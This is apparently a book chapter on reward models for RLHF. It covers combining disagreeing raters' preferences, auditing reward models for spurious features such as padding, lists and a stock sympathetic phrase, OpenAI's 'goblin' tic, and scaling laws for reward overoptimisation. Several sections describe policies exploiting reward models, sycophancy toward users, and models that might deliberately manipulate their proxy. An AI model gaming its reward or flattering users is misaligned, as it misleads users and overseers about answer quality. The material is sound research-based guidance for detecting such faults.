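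People with weak preferences choose less consistently, so their choices reveal a little about how much they care. If raters in the example chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the mild majority would pick the answer they like less 27% of the time and the strong minority only 2% of the time, so A would win just 45% of comparisons. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that even then, populations with different average utilities can produce the same win rates. It reports that collecting two comparisons from each rater instead of one can, under some conditions, reveal how preferences vary across the population. The time a rater takes to choose also gives some information about how strong their preference is.

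The developer could ask raters how much they care, but raters who know that their answers shape the product have a reason to exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 while two others give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what the rater wanted. The median is 6 either way, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating. But in the example with A and B, the median person prefers A, so a developer who uses the median to discourage exaggeration also ignores the minority with the most at stake.

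### Every way of combining preferences has a cost

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions such as voting, explains how a reward model ranks more than two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, a flexible enough reward model ranks the answers by the share of comparisons each one wins. This is equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may be one reason an assistant can sound bland.

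Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, who could equally be raters ranking three answers.

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each answer takes part in 46 individual comparisons. C wins 25, B wins 24 and A wins 20, so the Borda count puts C first. Instant-runoff voting drops C because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Head-to-head, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a circle. A third rule, ranked pairs, breaks the circle by ignoring the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B wins. The same preferences can therefore produce any of the three winners, depending on the rule.

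Many developers take the majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule to one that counts head-to-head wins. In the example, every answer has one win, so all three would get the same score regardless of how close each contest was.

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the policy also produced a paraphrase of C that raters liked equally. B would then win 37 of its 69 comparisons and C 36.5, counting ties as half, so B would move into first place without any rater changing their mind. Language models often produce paraphrases. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer must then decide what counts as a resemblance.

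Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect fix. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking, rank A above B whenever everyone does, and use only people's preferences between A and B to rank those two. With three or more options, the only rule that meets these requirements always copies the same person's ranking. The usual response is to relax the last requirement, as the Borda count does, and choose a rule whose faults are tolerable in the case at hand. A real reward model can also be worse than the rule it approximates. Because one set of parameters has to fit every comparison, a simple enough model can score the worse of two answers higher even when every rater agrees which is better.

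Another option is Nash learning from human feedback, which can mix several answers instead of picking a single winner. It trains a policy whose answers raters would prefer, on average, at least half the time over those of any other policy. In the example with 23 raters, the solution is to give B 64% of the time, A 27% and C, which the reward model scores highest, only 9%. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when raters make few random errors, this approach's worst-case loss in average utility is close to the smallest that any method can achieve using only anonymous comparisons. The approach suits story ideas better than refund rules, since two customers with the same question should get the same refund.

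### The objection that preferences are the wrong target

Tan and colleagues argue that developers should align an AI system with standards that fit its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with people's preferences. They want everyone affected to negotiate those standards. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, so a record of choices leaves out what makes an answer good. People can also prefer things that are unacceptable, or adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. Tan and colleagues still accept reward models for tasks such as buying groceries, planning trips or doing maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another and a single score can represent the result.

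Somebody still has to choose whose standard applies. Conitzer and colleagues make this point about constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to judge outputs. The developer has to decide who contributes to the list and how to combine their suggestions. Halpern and colleagues add that people must also use discretion when two principles conflict. Tan and colleagues themselves ask whose judgments count, and answer with procedures for reaching agreement instead of averaging preferences.

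The reply is right, but a developer can still make use of the objection. Raters asked which of two responses better fits the role of a good assistant can set aside some of their personal tastes, which may reduce disagreement about length and style. They will still disagree about what a good assistant should do, but people can at least read and argue over that dispute about standards, whereas training a reward model settles it inside the model's weights.

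### Predicting the spread of ratings

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, usually as a mean and a variance, to capture disagreement about that answer. The range describes differences between people or labelling conditions, so it would not shrink to a point even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A model trained on both halves isn't told which instruction applied. The researchers measured how much of the variation in predicted scores came from the answers. With the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A developer can use the same measure to check whether merging two datasets introduces a conflict. The absolute values are less informative,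 since a different version of the model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

Developers can also use the spread to make a policy more cautious. Suppose one answer has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The second has the higher mean, but the first ranks higher if the developer uses the score that 99% of judgments should exceed, which is 0.53 for the first and −0.83 for the second. In the experiment, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into misbehaving. A distributional model with cautious ranking did so on 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. Without cautious ranking, the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one on jailbreaks, at 32.1%. The improvement therefore came from the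 developer's decision to avoid answers that anyone might score very badly, which is a choice about whose objections count.

Distributional models are not yet good at recognising disagreement. Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds. Given one pair of responses that strongly divided raters and one on which raters agreed, the models identified the divisive pair 58% to 65% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Ordinary reward models did so 40% to 49% of the time. The mean-and-variance version predicted raters' choices as well as the ordinary models did. Distributional models are accurate enough to help select possibly divisive pairs for more raters to judge, but not to decide automatically which prompts are contentious.

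### Separate scores for groups or individuals

A developer who knows who is asking can give different people different answers. In the earlier example with A and B, if the answer each person likes less counts as zero utility, giving everyone A is worth 0.6 on average, giving everyone B is worth 1.6, and giving each group its favourite is worth 2.2. But the system has to recognise the groups. If it identifies both equally well, it must be right at least 73% of the time to do better than giving everyone B.

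Halpern and colleagues describe several designs that use more than one reward model. The usual one sorts raters into clusters by background or by the pattern of their choices, then fits a reward model to each cluster. A more recent one fits a small set of reward models without clustering the raters, so that the models' combined votes match how raters split on each pair of answers. The product can then show several answers, let users pick the model that suits them, or choose one of the models at random.

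Personal reward models go further. They learn a few dimensions of taste from everyone and estimate each user's position on them from a handful of choices, because nobody supplies enough comparisons to train a whole network. They are most useful for length, layout and level of detail, where serving one user well does not harm others. They are riskier when users ask for advice, because a model fitted to one person's approval can learn to reward answers that confirm what that person already believes. Halpern and colleagues cite calls to limit personalisation. They describe these designs without comparing their results, so a developer should test them against a simple setting such as "shorter answers".

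A less demanding method estimates only how reliable each rater is. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the gap between two answers' scores by a number for each rater. When the gap is 1, a rater whose number is 0.25 has a 56% chance of picking the higher-scoring answer, instead of the usual 73%. This works well for careless raters. But the model will also treat someone who consistently disagrees with the majority as unreliable and discount their choices. The developer should use this method only after repeat judgments have shown that the disagreement is mostly noise.

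Conitzer and colleagues propose separating prediction from the decision about how to combine people's views. One model predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer runs it for a sample that represents everyone the product affects, then combines the predicted ratings by an explicit rule. A group underrepresented among the raters can then get its proper weight, although predictions for it will rest on fewer examples.

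### Writing the decision into a specification

Some disagreements need one answer for everyone. For example, whether an assistant should explain how to discipline a pet physically is a product decision, and a vote among contractors is a poor way to make it. Whoever is responsible for the product should decide, write the decision down with examples, and have raters or a rubric judge apply it. Ambiguous requests can have a policy too, such as asking a clarifying question when the possible meanings lead to very different answers.

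A model that follows a written policy can still score badly in evaluation. On pairs from MultiPref where people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, Zhang and colleagues found that a prompted judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. They then used a distributional model to find the 50 most contentious prompts in WildBench, a benchmark drawn from real requests. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge chose compliance every time. Models that asked for clarification of an ambiguous request lost in five cases out of six. A developer who wants a model to refuse or ask for clarification should give the judge that policy, or leave such prompts out of general comparisons.

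### When to stop fitting one score

No single agreement rate separates safe projects from unsafe ones. The pilot should cover each kind of task separately, with about 100 pairs and five raters per pair. It should also record how strong each rater's preference is and repeat the judgments for some pairs.

| What the pilot finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Raters contradict themselves about as often as each other | Fit one score, with more labels or clearer instructions |
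| Stable but mild differences over length, layout or style | Fit one score and offer users a setting |
| Stable, strong preferences on both sides in more than about 10% of pairs | Don't fit one score; separate the groups or write a policy |
| Any stable disagreement about safety, rights or a serious cost to a minority | Decide the policy first, however small the minority |

The 10% threshold is a judgment call. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 both exceed it, at 11% and 15%, but both would fall below it if repeat judgments showed that half of those conflicts were noise. In the last case a percentage is the wrong test, because a small group can have a lot to lose, like the students who need to know about grants.

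A team that stops because its raters disagree can sometimes resolve the disagreement and try again. Suppose raters of the shop's replies to angry customers strongly disagree on 20% of pairs, and their reasons show that most of these conflicts are about whether to offer a discount. The shop can decide who gets a discount, add the rule to the raters' instructions, and rerun the pilot on replies that all follow it. If the remaining disagreements are mild and about tone, a single score is good enough.

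## Testing what a reward model rewards before using it

Once its raters mostly agree, the shop can train a reward model on their comparisons of replies to angry customers. Developers usually test such a model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons kept out of its training, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer raters preferred. But an accurate reward model can still reward a spurious feature, one that often accompanies good answers without making them good. Before using the reward model in training, the shop can look for such features by changing one thing about a reply and seeing how the score changes.

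### Why accuracy misses spurious features

Only the gap between two answers' scores matters in training, so a reward model can learn from any difference that helps predict the raters' choice. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted features in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, a common source of training data for open reward models, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. When only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model whose only input was whether an answer contained a list would fit these choices best by scoring the answer with the list 0.64 higher.

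A reward model can detect much more than whether an answer contains a list, but a list is far easier to detect than a sound argument. Raters may have chosen answers with lists because careful writers often use them. The data can distinguish a preference for lists from a preference for care only if it includes enough careful answers in prose and careless ones in list form.

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same accidental correlations. Suppose that in 90 of every 100 pairs the more thorough answer is also the longer one. A reward model that scores only thoroughness and another that scores only length will agree on those 90 pairs. If raters prefer the more thorough answer in 7 of the other 10, the two models' accuracies differ by just 4 points. But a policy trained against the length model can raise its score by padding its answers.

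### The paired-feature audit

The audit compares two versions of the same answer, one with the feature and one without.

1. Sample answers from the policy to at least 100 real prompts.
2. Have a language model rewrite each answer to add the feature and change nothing else, then rewrite the result to take the feature out again. If the original already has the feature, remove it first and then put it back.
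3. Score the two rewritten versions with the reward model, and record the gap.
4. Show the same two versions to three raters in random order, and take the majority choice.
5. Compare the reward model's choices with the raters'.

Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate two numbers from such pairs. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the feature higher, and it should be close to the share in which raters prefer that version. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the majority of raters.

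Here are some invented results for the shop, with 100 pairs for each feature.

| Feature added | Both favour it | Only the model does | Only the raters do | Model's rate | Raters' rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 22 | 43 | 8 | 65% | 30% | 51% |
| Numbered list | 52 | 12 | 10 | 64% | 62% | 22% |
| Confident tone | 30 | 25 | 23 | 55% | 53% | 48% |
| "I completely understand" | 9 | 71 | 2 | 80% | 11% | 73% |

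The reward model favours padding 35 percentage points more often than the raters do (95% confidence interval about 23 to 47). It also favours numbered lists, but so do the raters, so the shop has no reason to correct this. For confident tone, the model and the raters disagree on 48% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance, even though they favour it at almost the same rate. The model may be rewarding confidence in replies where the policy is guessing when a refund will arrive. Some of the disagreement will be noise, and the shop can find out how much by having a second panel of three judge the same pairs.

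The pet phrase is the worst problem, and we can use the score gap to estimate how common it could become. Suppose the phrase adds 0.5 to the score and appears in 2% of the starting policy's replies. By the earlier formula, the best policy uses it in 13% of replies when β is 0.25 and in 75% when β is 0.1.

### Why the audit rewrites each answer twice

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in an existing dataset doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long answers differ from short ones in many other ways. Rewriting each answer once doesn't isolate it either, because language models tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One misspelt review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o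 changed its opening so that it started with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two versions suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had not affected it.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions, and that the effect of those changes on the score doesn't depend on the feature. The wording of the instruction also matters, since "make this longer" can produce either padding or useful detail. A developer should therefore read some of the pairs before trusting the results. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

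### Length and format

Length bias is the oldest known example. Wang and colleagues review early work which found that answers grew longer during training, and that length accounted for much of the apparent gain from standard RLHF. More recent work in their survey found the same bias in process reward models, which scored longer reasoning steps higher even when the logic was unchanged.

Some of the reported bias may come from the way people measured it. When Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models, simple comparisons of long and short answers gave much larger effects than double rewriting. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. One of the models was designed to reduce another's biases, including length bias, but double rewriting showed less improvement than the simple comparison did.

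Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewriting, and had people judge 100 pairs for each of five features. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork data and three prompted judges. The models favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Raters liked the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models disagreed with raters most on jargon and on vague answers that make many broad claims, more than half the time in each case. In the training data, when only one answer had jargon, raters had chosen it just 54.4% of the time. A slight imbalance in the labels can therefore accompany a strong preference in the trained model, though the study did not prove that one caused the other.

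Replacing the reward model with a prompted judge would not have solved this. The three judges differed most from raters on length and vagueness, and they favoured sycophantic answers more often than people did. A developer should run the same audit on a judge.

The researchers tried to repair the reward models by adding the unwanted feature to rejected answers and training the models to keep scoring the original chosen answers higher. Disagreement with raters fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than raters did, so the extra training overcorrected them. This remedy makes sense only for features that fail the audit, and the audit is worth repeating afterwards.

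The models' average scores on RewardBench barely changed. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have seen neither the fault nor the repair.

### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a spurious feature that nobody would have thought to test for. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increase didn't look especially alarming at the time.

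The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the instructions for one of them, Nerdy, called for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI calls it a "reward signal" and does not specify whether it was a trained reward model or a prompted judge. Either could have associated creatures with playfulness.

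This comparison did not isolate the word's effect, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" and scoring the answer again would have shown how much the word itself contributed. OpenAI did not publish the size of the score differences. Still, goblins were concentrated under Nerdy and answers that mentioned them scored higher, which is good evidence that the reward encouraged them.

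OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread to answers without them. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with or without those instructions. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs helped spread the tic. Rewarded answers mentioned creatures, some of the model's answers went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training made such mentions more likely again. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

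OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction for Codex to suppress the creature words.

### Searching for features nobody has named

A developer can search for such tics before training by comparing high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. For example, the shop could sample 64 replies to each of 500 prompts, take the top-scoring and bottom-scoring quarters for each prompt, and count how many replies in each group contain each word or short phrase. If "goblin" appeared in 96 of the 8,000 top replies and 32 of the 8,000 bottom ones, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, even after checking thousands of words.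 The shop could then run the paired audit on that word to see whether it raises the score itself or just tends to appear alongside something that does.

Counting words will miss features such as vagueness, so somebody should also read the top and bottom replies side by side.

### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

Public benchmarks are a quick way to assess an existing reward model, but their record is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

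*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. In most of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The "ties" category comes closest to testing for spurious features. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally right, so their scores should differ less from each other than from the score of a wrong answer.

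The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tests when each model picked the best of 16 answers. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the result is weaker evidence that the benchmark can be used to choose between two good models.

The benchmark was much less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Even a top-scoring reward model gave much worse results if it came from a different base model than the policy, or if its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training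 recipe to their own base model and data, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Benchmarks for individual preferences are no better at predicting downstream results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores have rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two other benchmarks.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

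In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain one reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a reward model ranks four of the policy's answers correctly but scores them 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. After subtracting the mean, the best answer gets a weight of only 0.015, so the policy hardly changes. Scaling up all the scores would help, but it would also enlarge any mistaken gaps between other answers.

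The researchers measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

To test the theory, the researchers treated one strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained other reward models on pairs of answers it had ranked. The pairs came from the policy's own answers, an existing dataset, or a mixture of the two. The researchers also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale, then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against each reward model.

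| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. An average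 of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

High variance in a reward model's scores does not help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's score the most, but the true reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another. Best-of-n, by contrast, depends only on the order of the scores, which may partly explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

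A developer can measure both accuracy and reward variance on the policy that will be trained. Measuring the variance only requires scoring about ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts. Measuring accuracy requires new comparisons of the policy's own answers, but these are worth collecting because Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

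### Reward models that reason first

Wang and colleagues' survey reports that reward models that reason before giving a verdict do better in validation, but this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when developers use these models to train a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared models that reason with models that only answer, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Both kinds were trained to compare short stories, using verdicts from a larger reference judge. The researchers had trained that judge on Reddit votes.

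The reasoning models were more accurate than the answer-only models on held-out stories at every size. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the reward model to compare. According to the reference judge, the answer-only models produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead at the policies' best points was 126 Elo, or a win rate of about 67%. In a separate test, a reasoning model with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same model with 82.3% accuracy.

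These results depend heavily on the reference judge, which also answers without reasoning and comes from the same model family. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the answer-only side 52.5% of the time, which is no clear preference. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the difference. The experiment is good evidence that a few points of accuracy are a poor basis for choosing a reward model, but weak evidence against using reward models that reason.

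At the best point of one answer-only run, 94% of the policy's stories had the same opening line, and the reference judge still rated them highly. The repetition was obvious to anyone who read a few stories together, but a judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalise it.

### What an audit can clear

An audit can rule out a bias towards a particular feature only for the kinds of prompt and answer it covered, and only to within the sample's margin of error. In the shop's audit, the reward model might still favour numbered lists up to 11 percentage points more often than raters do. Reducing the margin of error from 9 points to 3 would take about 900 pairs instead of 100. Testing two features separately also doesn't rule out a bias towards the combination, since a confident tone may raise the score only when it comes with a list.

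The comparison with raters also assumes that the raters are right. If they fall for flattery or miss a false claim, a reward model that makes the same mistakes will pass the audit. The audit therefore can't replace the earlier test, which used planted errors. It also doesn't cover answers that the policy doesn't yet write, so the developer has to keep checking during training.

The audit also doesn't show what the policy will learn from the reward. Testing OpenAI's reward on conversations using the Nerdy personality could have revealed that it gave higher scores to responses mentioning goblins, but not that the trained model would also mention them in conversations without that personality.

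## Estimating how much optimisation a reward model will bear

A reward model that passes its audit can still do damage, because training and best-of-n sampling both favour the highest-scoring answers, which include the ones the reward model overrates most. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the shop's replies contains a phrase that earns far too high a score. An audit of 100 replies would miss the phrase 90% of the time. Customers would see it in 0.4% of replies with best-of-4 sampling, but in 63% with best-of-1,000.

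Reinforcement learning has the same effect when β is low, as in the earlier example of "I completely understand". The reward model is the same in every case, so its safety depends on how hard the developer optimises against it.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking quality throughout an optimisation run would have taken too many human labels, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in every pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments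 and PPO in others.

The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both are fitted constants with different values for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty of the same name. The best-of-n formula, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, still fitted when tested up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very short runs.

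Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, α − 2β*d* = 0, so

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

and the gain at the peak is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, α − β log *d* − β = 0, so

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the gain is β*d*.

Suppose a developer fits α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*. The peak is then at *d* = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which reaches 4 nats when *n* is about 147.

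| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The curve is so flat near the top that 16 samples give 90% of the best possible gain with about a ninth of the computation. The peak is also hard to locate, since raising β by 10% moves it from 147 samples to 73. A developer who isn't sure where the peak is should therefore choose a small n.

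For reinforcement learning, suppose the fit gives α = 1 and β = 0.5. The peak is then at 7.4 nats, and raising β by 10% moves it to 5.1. Using the best-of-n value of β, 0.25, in this formula would put the peak at 403 nats, so a developer can't use constants from one method to predict the other.

Larger proxy reward models had lower values of β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, whereas training on the same 2,000 four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than a smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That is mildly reassuring for developers who move to a larger policy, although Gao and colleagues tested only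 two sizes.

### What the KL penalty did

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its size, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, a developer can get the same protection by saving checkpoints during training and picking the best one.

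KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation across different methods. Reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the reward model's score or the gold score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) found that the gold score of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy peaked at 27 nats with PPO and 39 with GRPO. Best-of-n would need more than a trillion samples to reach 27 nats. A limit of 4 nats therefore means little unless the developer measured it with the same method and a similar policy and reward model.

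A more basic limitation is that the gold scorer is itself a reward model. One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. But with 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

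The experiment therefore measured how far one reward model departs from another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between labels and what people want, including cases where raters choose an answer that only looks right. If the policy also learns to exploit raters' mistakes, quality could start to fall earlier than these curves suggest. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

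### How much optimisation more data allows

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget, the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

In a simplified model, answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the best of *m* random answers beats the average by at most σ√(2 log *m*). *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, so they can at most identify the best of 2*M*. A policy with a KL budget of *K* can gain at most σ√(2*K*). The smaller limit applies, so once *K* exceeds log *M*, moving the policy further has no additional guaranteed benefit and risks overoptimisation.

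Ten times as much data adds log 10 to log *M*, so it supports only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log *n* − 1, so ten times the comparisons can support at most about ten times the samples. Even that may be too many, because the procedure that Aouad and colleagues prove will work depends on log √*M*, which would allow only 1.15 more nats, or about three times the samples.

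More data also raises the best achievable quality only slightly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √(log *M*) by 12%, and the 90,000 extra labels could cost $540,000 at the earlier rate of up to $6 per comparison. The gain would be somewhat larger if most of the answers in the data were irrelevant to a given prompt, because *M* in the formula would then be the smaller number of relevant comparisons.

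To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

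This is good evidence that the benefit of more comparisons grows roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. The square root fitted better with the larger proxies, but plain log *M* fitted slightly better with the smallest proxy and noisy labels. The fits were also for how high the gold score rose, not how many nats that took, so the figure of 2.3 nats is based mainly on the theory.

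The tests used no human preferences and no policy training. The researchers imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 answers. They increased *M* by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results don't show the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts. A developer can use the formula to judge whether more data is worth buying, but has to measure where the peak is.

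### Why high scores overstate quality

Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from plain noise. Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus a random error, both normally distributed and independent of each other. Measured from the average, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

$$s \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

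If answer quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, error makes up half of a high score on average. When both variances are 1, the best of 16 answers scores 2.5 on average and has a quality of 1.25, while the best of 1,000 scores 4.6 and has a quality of 2.3. The gap between score and quality nearly doubles, but quality also improves, so a widening gap is not in itself a reason to stop optimising.

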